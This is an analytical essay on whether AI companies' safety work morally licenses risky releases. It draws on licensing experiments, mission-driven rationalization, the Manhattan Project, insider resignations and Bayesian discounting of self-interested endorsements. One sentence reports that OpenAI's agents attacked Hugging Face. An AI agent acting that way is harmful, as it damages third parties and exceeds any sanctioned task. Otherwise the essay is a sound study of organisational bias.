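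Studies have not supported the idea that licensing requires ambiguity. That idea is central to the credentials account and is the main reason to expect licensing in a decision as unclear as whether to release an AI model. Rotella and colleagues found that ambiguity made no difference. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that people see a failure to do good as more ambiguous than an active wrong, but found reliable licensing only for active wrongs, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Ambiguity does seem to help people interpret evidence in their own favour, as the bargaining experiments found, but they can do that without first doing a good deed.

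### Managers and companies

In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues put participants in a situation like that of an AI company. Participants imagined managing a factory in an industry where all manufacturers had agreed to run expensive pollution filters 60% of the time, and chose how long to run theirs. An earlier experiment with 14 to 17 people per group had found that people cooperated less after writing about their own good qualities. The new experiments, with 150 Dutch students and 940 American adults, found no such effect. Nearly half the participants did not write about themselves as instructed, but the result was the same among those who did.

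If this applied to AI, executives who had just described their company as responsible would be no more likely to break an agreement to slow down. But writing a flattering story is a much weaker good deed than years of safety research, and the factory was imaginary.

Ormiston and Wong's *License to Ill* (2013) examines 49 companies from the 2002 Fortune 500 list of large American companies, selected because their chief executives had received enough press coverage to analyse. Nealon, writing for UC Riverside, where Wong worked, reports that companies with a record of socially responsible behaviour were more likely to behave irresponsibly later, with roughly one bad act for every five good ones. The tendency was stronger when the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

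This is the evidence that most resembles the charge against AI companies, since several of their leaders present themselves as unusually responsible. But the study can't show that the good acts caused the bad ones. A large company with many projects may do more of both. Or a company that plans to do something bad may try to improve its reputation first, in which case the planned bad act causes the good one. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found this second pattern in individuals. Participants who expected to turn down a black job candidate, and feared that this might look racist, first tried to establish that they weren't racist.

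The one-to-five ratio also leaves out the size of each act. Five safety papers would not offset the release of a model that causes a catastrophe, just as five charitable donations would not offset an oil spill.

Famous scandals add little to the evidence. Nealon's article mentions BP, whose chief executive said in 2008 that its safety record was among the best in the industry. Two years later, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* also cites Enron and Volkswagen. Writers choose these examples because the companies ended in disgrace, and rarely mention companies that praised their own safety record and had no disaster.

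A much larger analysis has a different weakness. *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* reports that companies that exceed their target for social performance afterwards do less good or more harm, and that companies that fall short do the opposite. Its supplement gives results from 7,412 observations. But the researchers set each company's target from its own past scores and those of similar companies, and any score that depends partly on luck tends to return to normal after an unusual year. A company with unusually few accidents one year will probably have more the next, even if nobody there feels licensed to be careless.

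Two other findings give the licensing explanation some support. The pattern was weaker in companies with more short-term investors, who limit executives' freedom, and a simple return to normal would not obviously predict that. In separate experiments, managers' views of their company and of themselves helped explain their choices. So a good record may license later bad behavior by managers, but the company data could easily exaggerate the effect.

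List and Momeni avoided these problems with a field experiment, described in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. They hired more than 1,500 workers and varied whether the company did something socially responsible. When it did, 24% more workers neglected their main duties. This is the best evidence that good deeds can cause bad behaviour in a real workplace, but in this experiment ordinary workers behaved badly after their employer had done the good deed. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be an engineer who skips a tedious check because the company has a famous safety team.

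Other workers may respond in the opposite way. Burbano and Chiles (2018) found that full-time American workers said they would be less willing to lie to an employer that did good, apparently because they would feel worse about it. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than the behaviour List and Momeni observed. Still, it is hard to predict from these two studies whether a visible safety programme would make an AI company's staff more or less careful.

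### How much weight the charge can bear

The evidence gives very little support to the claim that publishing a lot of safety research makes an AI company take more risks. The average effect of a good deed on later behaviour is probably small and could be zero, and good deeds sometimes lead to more good deeds. No experiment has tested whether good deeds have either effect on AI companies. A critic who wants to show that a company is reckless would do better to examine its releases, because its safety papers are almost no evidence of recklessness.

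The charge of licensing is somewhat more plausible for decisions that the company makes in public. If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing happens when people are being watched, and the world is watching the big AI companies. But licensing would then work mainly through reputation. Leaders would take a risk because they expect others to forgive it, and they could see the danger clearly while doing so. That would give journalists and regulators a reason to judge each release separately from the company's record, but it would not be evidence that the leaders have deceived themselves. Licensing might also work through people's private self-image, but Rotella and colleagues call the evidence for that inconclusive.

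The same analysis predicts no licensing for decisions that outsiders never see, such as how fast to train an internal model. This prediction is uncertain, because colleagues watch executives even when the public can't.

This research doesn't give defenders of the companies much support either. The reliable evidence for consistency comes from people who agreed to a small favour and then to a larger one of a similar kind. This doesn't show that a company which publishes safety research will turn down a profitable release.

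### Costly and cheap good deeds

The effect of a good deed on later behaviour may depend on how much the person gave up to do it. In *Paying to Be Nice*, Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012) propose that people who give something up to do good conclude that they are the kind of person who does good, and then act accordingly. People learn little about themselves from a good deed that requires no sacrifice, so it is less likely to lead to more good behaviour and may even license bad behaviour. A laboratory experiment and a large field experiment both supported this.

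Much safety research requires little sacrifice because it also improves the product, as Anthropic's training on people's ratings does. Delaying a finished model, as Anthropic did with the first Claude and Meta did with Muse, sacrifices revenue and possibly a lead over competitors. If Gneezy and colleagues are right, licensing is more likely after research that also improves the product than after a delay, and a company that has just delayed a model should be more willing to do so again.

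The wider evidence is mixed on whether more demanding good deeds make people more likely to behave consistently afterwards. The favours in foot-in-the-door studies are usually small, yet they produce the most reliable consistency. However, Ferguson and colleagues note that larger first requests tend to produce more consistency than smaller ones, as the theory predicts. Donnelly and colleagues list how demanding the first deed is as one of several proposed explanations, and say that when consistency or licensing occurs is "not well-understood".

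Good deeds that require a sacrifice are still more informative than easy ones, even if the sacrifice doesn't change anyone's later behaviour. A company that gives up months of revenue by delaying a product for safety probably cared more about safety to begin with, so outsiders can reasonably expect it to be more careful next time.

### Data that would test it

Comparing the dates of safety papers and risky releases would not show whether the papers license the releases, because the two might appear close together for other reasons. Like Merritt and colleagues' participants, a company that plans a risky release may do something good first, in this case by publishing safety work. A company might also publish safety work to make up for an earlier mistake. Ferguson and colleagues found reliable evidence that individuals compensate in this way, with an effect of 0.27 across studies that measured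 good behaviour after a bad deed. Or the company may publish its safety results on the day it launches the model they describe.

A better test would use publicity whose timing the company did not choose. Luck partly decides which borderline papers of similar quality an academic conference accepts. If licensing occurs, teams whose safety papers were narrowly accepted should then spend less time testing their models, or ask for more exceptions to the safety rules, than teams whose papers were narrowly rejected. One company would probably have too few such papers, so several would have to share their records.

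A company could also test its own reviewers by asking them to judge imaginary release decisions, with half of the case files, chosen at random, beginning with a summary of the company's safety achievements. If reviewers approved more releases in the files with those summaries, although the facts about the models were no better, the company would know that its record was influencing them. It would need about 700 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.15 four times out of five if each person judged one case, but far fewer if every reviewer judged many cases of both kinds.

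To test audiences, researchers could show journalists, legislators and members of the public the same description of a model released before testing was complete. Some readers would also learn about the company's safety research, some about a large donation it made to a hospital, and some about neither. Everyone would see the same independent test results for the model, so the company's record would give them little further reason to trust the model. If readers who learned about the donation judged the release more leniently, that would support the credits account, because a gift to a hospital is no evidence that a model is safe. If only the safety research made readers more lenient, that would support the credentials account.

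## How a good mission can justify harmful means

A leader who skips a safety check because the company has already done so much good is engaging in moral licensing. Another leader might skip the same check because it would take three weeks, and a less careful rival could take the lead in that time and make the world less safe. This leader doesn't need past good deeds as a justification, because skipping the check seems like the right thing to do.

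The reasoning starts with people believing that their group does more good than its rivals. If they are right, the group's success is good for everyone, and they have a duty to help it succeed. Anything that threatens that success then looks harmful, such as a competitor's product, a new law or a colleague who wants more testing. Acts they would normally condemn, such as keeping bad news from a regulator, begin to look like ways to serve the mission.

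This reasoning is sometimes sound. An ambulance driver, for example, is usually right to break the speed limit. But we know that ambulances save lives, whereas the belief that one AI company is safer than another is uncertain, and it is convenient for the people who work at the supposedly safer company.

High stakes make the problem worse. Suppose a company believes that human extinction is one percentage point less likely if it leads than if a rival does. With about eight billion people alive, its lead is then worth 80 million lives on average. By this arithmetic, an act that kills 1,000 people is justified if it raises the company's chance of leading by more than one in 80,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so anyone who wants to go ahead can assume that the act helps enough. If the company's lead instead made extinction one point more likely, the same arithmetic would justify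 almost any sacrifice to slow AI down. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the company's lead lowers or raises the risk, which is the question on which its staff are least neutral.

Moral licensing and mission-based reasoning should lead to different behaviour. If a company's past good deeds make its leaders feel entitled to do harm, that harm need not help the company win. A mission excuses only acts that seem to serve it, and the excuse should no longer hold once the rival stops being a threat. People who think they have served the cause also have no reason to feel guilty or to make up for the harm later.

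Such a leader is rationalizing only if something other than the mission, such as ambition or the wish for revenue, really produced the act.

### Harm on an employer's behalf

Organisational psychologists study a broader version of this behaviour. In 2010 Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell examined unethical acts that employees commit to benefit their organisation, which they called "unethical pro-organizational behaviour". They asked employees whether they would, for example, misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good. Those who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to do such things when they also believed strongly in returning favours.

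Loyalty mattered, then, when combined with a sense of owing something. AI companies give their staff reasons to feel grateful, including high pay and work that many of them find meaningful. But these surveys measured what people said they would do. Pooling similar surveys in a meta-analysis can make the average more precise, but it doesn't show how people behave. Surveys also cannot easily show that loyalty causes the willingness to mislead. And because employees can exaggerate the merits of an ordinary product without believing in a moral mission, this research provides little evidence about whether such a mission makes the behaviour more likely.

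Experiments on cheating could provide better evidence by varying who gets the money when a participant lies. The best-known are from a 2013 paper by Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely, which reported that people cheat more when others benefit too. Gino and Ariely also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty that its journal retracted in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data. Both deny fabricating anything. The retraction does not show that the 2013 results are wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely on them. Even a reliable result of this kind would concern small sums for other participants, which is very different from a company believing it is protecting humanity. The claim that missions lead AI companies astray therefore depends more on theory and particular cases than on experiments.

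### Who joins, what they share and who leaves

A group can greatly overestimate its own value even if none of its members reasons badly. Suppose a company's real effect on the risk of catastrophe is zero. A thousand researchers each make an honest estimate of that effect, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the 100 who think best of the company go to work there, the staff will believe on average that it lowers the risk by about 1.75 percentage points. They will also find that their colleagues agree, and may take this as confirmation.

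Something similar may have happened when the companies were founded. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the people now running the leading laboratories are those who could convince themselves that building superintelligence was acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people in 2015 thought aligning it might be as hard as launching a rocket, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." They knew many of the founders, but they offer much of their account of the founders' psychology as a guess. They also declined to build superintelligence themselves, and have their own reasons to think badly of those who chose to try.

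Once people join, they share the rewards. Anthropic's employees begin to receive their stock after six months, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and after that they get richer if the company grows. The rewards are also social, and an employee who decides that the company does harm has to think less of their own and their friends' work.

Doubters may also leave. If the ten most doubtful of the 100 researchers resign, the average belief rises only from about 1.75 to 1.80 points, so departures push the group's opinion toward the extreme much less than hiring does. But those ten were probably the most likely to object in meetings, so their absence could affect decisions more than you would expect from the small change in the average.

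However, some doubters at Anthropic stay and speak publicly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hubinger and at least one other employee publicly endorsed Coxon's warning while staying at the company. This is strong evidence that some staff can speak about the danger, but weaker evidence about whether they can easily question the belief that Anthropic should be the company to face it.

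### Bénabou's model of shared denial

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou models when one person's denial makes other people's denial more likely. People in the model feel hope or dread about the future, so bad news hurts before anything bad has happened. Everyone receives the same news, but people have some choice in how they interpret and remember it. Those who explain it away avoid the dread but make worse decisions.

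Bénabou finds that denial is contagious when it harms other people and self-limiting when it benefits them, because other people's denial changes what a realist has to face. If my colleagues' denial leads them to do something that will hurt me, each additional colleague in denial makes the truth worse for me and increases my temptation to ignore it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Eleven engineers are building an AI model when test results suggest that it is dangerous. Each can accept the results and stop work, or explain them away and carry on. Every engineer who carries on adds to a danger that all eleven will face, so an engineer who accepts the results feels half a unit of dread for each colleague who carries on. Explaining the results away prevents this dread but later causes that engineer three units of harm, perhaps through wasted years and a damaged reputation.

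If two colleagues are in denial, facing the truth causes an engineer one unit of discomfort and denial causes three, so the engineer accepts the results. If all ten are in denial, facing the truth causes five units, and denial becomes more comfortable. The two choices are equally uncomfortable when six colleagues are in denial. The same team with the same test results could therefore end up mostly accepting them or mostly denying them, depending on how it started.

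Now suppose the bad news is only that the product will sell poorly. Colleagues who refuse to believe it work harder, which makes everyone's shares worth a little more. A realist feels four units of dread if no colleagues are in denial, and half a unit less for each one who is. Denial still does three units of harm, so an engineer is better off in denial only while fewer than two colleagues are. With more than two in denial, an engineer does better to face the facts and benefit from their extra work. A few engineers may therefore fool themselves, but denial does not spread to the rest.

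Both patterns could occur at an AI company. If staff underestimate how much their work adds to the risk of catastrophe, everyone is exposed to the danger, including colleagues who see it clearly. This is the contagious kind of denial, and it could spread between companies as well as within them. But if staff overestimate how much good the company does, investors may believe them and drive up the value of its shares, so a realist who owns shares can profit without joining in. The model does not determine which effect is larger.

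*Groupthink* (2013) does suggest paying special attention to leaders. According to its published abstract, both realism and delusion trickle down from the top of a hierarchy. A chief executive's mistakes affect an engineer much more than the reverse, so the engineer has more to dread from a deluded boss and more reason to adopt the boss's view. Bénabou also identifies a tension in how organisations treat dissent. Before anyone knows whether the news will be bad, members benefit from protecting people who would report it. Once most of them are in denial, a colleague who keeps raising the news threatens their peace of mind, and they would rather the colleague kept quiet.

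This is a theory of how groups could behave, and no data on AI companies supports it. Some of Anthropic's staff speak openly about extinction, so any shared denial there is probably about the company's own contribution to the danger.

### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, justified their work much as AI companies do. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined for that reason. In a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he could see from the beginning that his presence was "not really justified", but he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. He kept working, unhappily, until he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project long before. He then resigned.

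*Rotblat* (2009), a web page that introduces Joseph Rotblat's 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project", calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Officials suspected him of spying, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home. He was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they did not hear from him the reasons that might have influenced them.

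Some of the other scientists may not have known in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project. But almost everyone was still at work when Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test of the bomb. In his article, Rotblat recalled the reasons that colleagues with moral concerns gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these colleagues thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others said the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Still others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no such concerns and were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

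The scientists kept working on the bomb after their original reason had gone. For anyone who would have worked on it without a German threat, that threat doesn't fully explain the work. But a new reason isn't necessarily a rationalization. The war with Japan was killing many people, and a scientist could honestly have concluded in 1945 that the bomb would shorten it. The curiosity and career concerns that some colleagues mentioned are more revealing, because those motives had nothing to do with Germany and had presumably been there all along. All of this evidence comes from the man who left, writing from memory forty years later.

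Scientists who stayed on the atomic bomb project did not always approve of how the bomb would be used. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* describes how petitions, including one by the physicist Leo Szilard, went unheeded before the United States bombed Japanese cities. Many scientists then organised to prevent the bomb from being used again, and groups that later became the Federation of American Scientists campaigned for international control of nuclear energy. So people who stay on a dangerous project to influence it may have little say over how others use the result, though their experience may give them some authority afterwards.

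Some AI leaders have also given reasons for building AI that would apply even if they had no rivals. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Musk in June 2025 saying that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." This resembles the curiosity Rotblat described. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI researchers now cite the danger of China getting there first, which was not the reason they gave when OpenAI began. This change is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because Chinese AI has improved enormously since 2015 and a sincere person's reasons should change with the facts. It would be stronger evidence if China accepted limits and the same researchers found another reason to continue.

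### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

At Anthropic, the belief that corresponds to the German threat is that competitors cannot be trusted to lead. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined the company in October 2024 and came to lead a research infrastructure team, argues that this belief has begun to distort the company's judgment. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on November 26, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he thinks the company was founded on a sincere premise, that it selects for altruistic people, and that Amodei cares deeply about the world.

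Zarkesh thinks the problem starts with these good intentions. People who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety principles to stay at the frontier. He gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would make a decision that risked falling behind. He thinks this helps explain how Anthropic moved from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all to regarding progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. The dated record of its policies can help test whether that change occurred.

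Zarkesh then argues that the company has done harm by speeding up the race. It did this by advancing the frontier itself, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and helping China through distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. He is more concerned that the company's "dogmatic and hawkish" views of competitors and China have hampered cooperation.

He thinks the two harms are connected. Anthropic justifies advancing the frontier largely by its distrust of the others who might lead. If it trusted them more, its own acceleration would be harder to defend on safety grounds, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Earlier experiments on convenient beliefs about other people found this kind of bias in one game but not in another. Zarkesh describes how such a bias might arise in a company whose staff are trying to do good.

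The incentive also affects individuals. People whose identity depends on being altruistic find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh found this possibility deeply unsettling, and it became harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. He describes a position in which "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He says he did not appreciate the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left, because his intelligent and well-meaning colleagues shared many of his biases. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) adds that while at Anthropic he had described the company's culture as a kind of hive mind.

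The letter is mainly about what Anthropic should do now. Any agreement to slow AI down will need some trust between the companies, because some cases will be ambiguous even with outside evaluators. Zarkesh welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies normally guard closely. He calls this an olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He also admits that OpenAI may favour a limit based on this measure out of self-interest, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

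He worries that there will be reasonable objections to every possible limit. Anthropic's staff may struggle to tell whether they reject a proposal because it is flawed or because it would make them lose their lead. A flawed proposal lets them judge in their own favor, as the ambiguous lawsuit let participants do in the bargaining experiments.

Coxon had made a similar point in September, writing in his resignation thread that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood it well, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly", so they felt they had to build the technology themselves. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the two companies take risks for different reasons. A mission can only excuse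 risks for people who believe in it, so the excuse should be more tempting at Anthropic than at a company where many staff haven't thought deeply about catastrophe.

Neither man shows that Anthropic's distrust is mistaken. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only months before Zarkesh wrote. Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical reasons, according to IT之家.

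### Amodei's defence

Amodei had answered much of this in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who has investigated AI companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin had listed actions that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's stated caution, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied that many of them followed from the race to the top. He also listed choices that improved safety at a commercial cost, such as strict biological safeguards, support for a California safety law and a delay to the company's Mythos model. He thinks these choices far outweigh the actions on Calvin's list.

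These sacrifices are good evidence against the view that safety is only a cover story for profit. They are weaker evidence against Zarkesh, who agrees that Anthropic makes real sacrifices. People who sincerely believe in a mission should be willing to give up money for it, but they should resist giving up the lead, because the mission seems to depend on it. A decision that lets rivals catch up is therefore stronger evidence against Zarkesh's account than forgone revenue is.

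Anthropic has made at least one decision of that kind. Zarkesh himself credits it with delaying its next frontier training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Amodei also says the company has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. But Calvin's list included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, this would rule out any precaution that made the company lose first place. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, and the comment conflicts with his view that the race to the top can work even for a company that isn't in the lead.

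The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and objects that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That complaint was fair on September 13, but the delayed training run has since made it less convincing. Amodei and Coxon differ on how to respond to the danger. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei describes Anthropic's approach as a middle way between not building AI and building it recklessly fast.

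### What people who leave can prove

Former employees are most useful as witnesses to what they saw and heard. Coxon says executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. If so, their warnings are not simply marketing. Colleagues who still work at Anthropic have supported him on this. He resigned two months before his Anthropic stock would have vested, so he gave up money to speak out, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

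His evidence about Anthropic's conduct is much weaker. He had worked there for only four months. A headline on Huamani's (2026) report, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, gave him three years at the lab, but that was his combined time at OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in the future.

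Zarkesh stayed for nearly two years and saw more, but his central claim is about why people hold their beliefs, which nobody can observe directly, even in themselves. If Kunda is right that people do not notice their own motivated reasoning, then Zarkesh's conclusion after leaving that he had engaged in it is an interpretation of his past and could be wrong. He also has a reason to believe it now, because people want to think they chose correctly, whether they left a job or stayed. He says that hundreds of conversations outside the company strengthened his reservations. Those conversations may have corrected the bias of his old surroundings, or he may have moved from one like-minded group to another.

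The number of people who leave is also weak evidence of how well a company's leaders reason. Any large company with a frightening product will probably have a few resignations, whether or not its leaders reason well. The small number of departures from Anthropic doesn't vindicate it either, because good pay and careful selection would also keep people there. And no current or former employee can say from experience what would have happened without the company.

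Confidentiality agreements limit what even well-placed insiders can disclose. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safety at Anthropic for two years and left in February 2026, wrote that its staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he says that two internal documents he wrote describe this in more detail, and that he would like to share them but his confidentiality agreements prevent it. Anthropic could release him from those agreements, or let its embedded evaluators read the documents and report whether they describe specific decisions in which the company overrode a safety concern for fear of falling behind.

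## How much to discount a convenient belief

Even if Anthropic's staff believed in their company's mission mainly because the belief made them rich and let them think well of themselves, the world might still be safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. APA Blog's *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) gives the example of Nazi Germany, which banned smoking in some places. That is no argument against smoking bans, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

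Nobody has comparable evidence about whether racing makes AI safer, so outsiders rely partly on the judgment of people who know the companies well, and it matters how those people formed that judgment. The forum essay *The Genetic Fallacy* compares this to taking advice from the chess computer Deep Blue. Most people can't check its moves, but they can trust it because they know how it searches for good ones. If they learned that a programmer had made it favour queen moves, they would trust it less, even if they had found no fault in its latest move.

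A bad origin rarely shows that a belief is false, though a good one can support it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers at random and so is unreliable but still gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. A source counts against a belief only if it is "anti-reliable", or wrong more often than right, and Klement sees little reason to think that wishful thinking is. So a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by exposing its historical or psychological origins, usually removes a reason to hold the belief without giving a reason to deny it.

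### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose a listener thinks the claim that racing lowers the risk of catastrophe is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. When somebody endorses the claim, the listener should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the endorsement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a listener starts out 50% confident in the claim, and a neutral expert would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The ratio of those probabilities is 4, so the expert's endorsement raises the listener's confidence to 80%. A leader who profits from racing might endorse the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. That ratio is about 1.19, so the leader's endorsement raises the listener's confidence from 50% to only about 54%.

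| Speaker | Endorses if true | Endorses if false | Confidence after an endorsement | Confidence after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| Leader who profits | 0.95 | 0.8 | 54% | 20% |

The leader's endorsement barely supports the claim, but it isn't evidence against it. A listener who took the leader for a neutral expert, and then learned about the leader's shares, should drop from 80% to 54% confidence. This drop only removes confidence the listener should never have had, though it is large enough that it can look like evidence against the claim. The endorsement should lower the listener's confidence below the initial 50% only if the leader would be more likely to endorse the claim if it were false than if it were true. This could happen if a company only bothered to defend its racing when the case for it was weak.

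Agreement among leaders adds less evidence than it seems to. If five leaders like this one independently endorsed the claim, the listener would reach about 70% confidence, and it would take about eight to match one neutral expert. But AI leaders share incentives, read each other's essays and hire each other's staff, so their endorsements are far from independent.

All of these probabilities are invented, and the important one is how often a leader would endorse the claim if it were false. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, discusses when it is fair to assume someone is biased, using an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you disagrees, then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, but not if you also know that he judges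 such contests professionally and has trained himself to avoid favouritism. So a critic needs to identify a factor that tends to bias people and check for anything that might offset it.

AI leaders could die in the catastrophe themselves, which may offset some of their bias. If that lowered their chance of endorsing a false claim from 0.8 to 0.6, the listener's confidence in the claim would be 61% instead of 54%.

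These calculations cover only the fact that a leader endorses the claim. Leaders also give arguments, and anyone who can check an argument should judge it on its merits. The discount applies to the parts a listener has to take on trust, such as a leader's account of how rivals behave in private. It also applies to the choice of evidence, since a leader can tell the truth about three rivals that copied a safety practice and leave out the four that didn't.

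### Whether leaders should discount their own beliefs

In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip argues that people should be wary of their own convenient beliefs too. He imagines a billionaire who takes up economics and sincerely concludes, with sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft. The billionaire's financial interests would have led him to this conclusion anyway, and it would be quite a coincidence if unbiased reasoning had led him to the same one.

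Worsnip treats the convenience of a belief as "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence about how well someone has reasoned rather than about the question itself. He concludes that people who notice that a belief is convenient should become less confident in it but need not give it up. Suppose an executive is 90% sure that racing lowers risk. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she has weighed the evidence fairly, and that if she hasn't, a fair reading would support only 40% confidence. Her confidence should then be 65%, the average of the two.

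Worsnip adds that the coincidence becomes harder to believe when someone's convenient beliefs form a pattern. Each of the seven arguments for racing might be right, but an executive who accepts all seven and no argument for restraint should worry more about bias than one who accepts two. Hubinger's warning about extinction breaks the pattern, which is a reason to trust his judgment somewhat more on other questions.

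Some philosophers reject this kind of discount because they think confidence should depend only on how strongly the evidence really supports a belief. On their view, if the case for racing is good, the executive who drops to 65% is making a mistake. Worsnip replies that people can't follow this rule reliably, because biased reasoning feels the same as unbiased reasoning. Those who try to follow it will keep their convenient beliefs whether or not the evidence supports them.

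White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is one of the sceptics. According to Worsnip, White thinks that learning about an irrelevant influence should at most prompt someone to re-examine the arguments. Worsnip objects that the same motive will bias the re-examination. White also points out that many beliefs have harmless causes of this kind. He would not know that David Hume was born in 1711 if he hadn't studied philosophy, but that is no reason to doubt the date. Worsnip agrees, because having studied philosophy does not suggest that White reasoned badly about the date.

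Working at an AI company influences people in both ways, since they learn things outsiders don't know and acquire shares. Worsnip's position seems right for an executive whose mistake could kill other people, because she cannot tell by introspection which influence produced her belief. Outsiders don't need to settle the dispute because, as Ballantyne notes, philosophers on both sides of the debate about disagreement accept that one can discount another person's testimony for bias.

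### Are calls to slow down against the companies' interests?

In the table, a leader who refuses to endorse racing lowers the listener's confidence to 20%, as much as a neutral expert who refuses would. The leader would rarely refuse whether the claim were true or false, but would refuse four times as often if it were false. People who speak against their own interests can therefore be very informative.

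Klement is more cautious. He describes a politician who takes a position on gun control even though it costs her campaign contributions, and says it would be a fallacy to conclude that she must be right. Her sacrifice shows that she is probably sincere, but how strongly that supports her position depends on how well she understands gun control. AI leaders understand their own models better than almost anyone.

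Commentators disagree about whether the lab leaders' calls for pacing go against their interests. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had put safety over growth "even at a cost". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) described how the two companies might benefit. Both were preparing to sell shares and had political goals before the midterm elections. Warning about their own models could help them present themselves as cautious market leaders and influence the rules they would have to follow. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI.

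Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, so the share sale can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which costs more than making a public statement. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already signed the July petition for ways to slow AI. Most of them have little say in corporate strategy, so they probably didn't sign as part of a plan to win over investors.

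Outside critics have attributed opposite motives to the same warnings. President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News. In China, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that the American companies wanted to keep their dominance of the market. People can think of a motive for almost any statement, so a plausible one is weak evidence by itself. The article's more useful observation, which anyone can check, is that the companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing new models. Global Times is a state-run newspaper in a rival country, but that doesn't refute the observation.

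The dispute is about how often leaders would call for a slowdown if AI were not very dangerous. Now suppose the claim is that AI is dangerous enough to need slowing, and a listener again starts at odds of 1 to 1. If such calls hurt the company, a leader might make one with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, which would raise the listener's confidence to 89%. If they help the company, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6, which would raise it only to 60%. Even then, the call is slight evidence that the danger is real. People who dismiss the danger because the warnings are good marketing commit the genetic fallacy.

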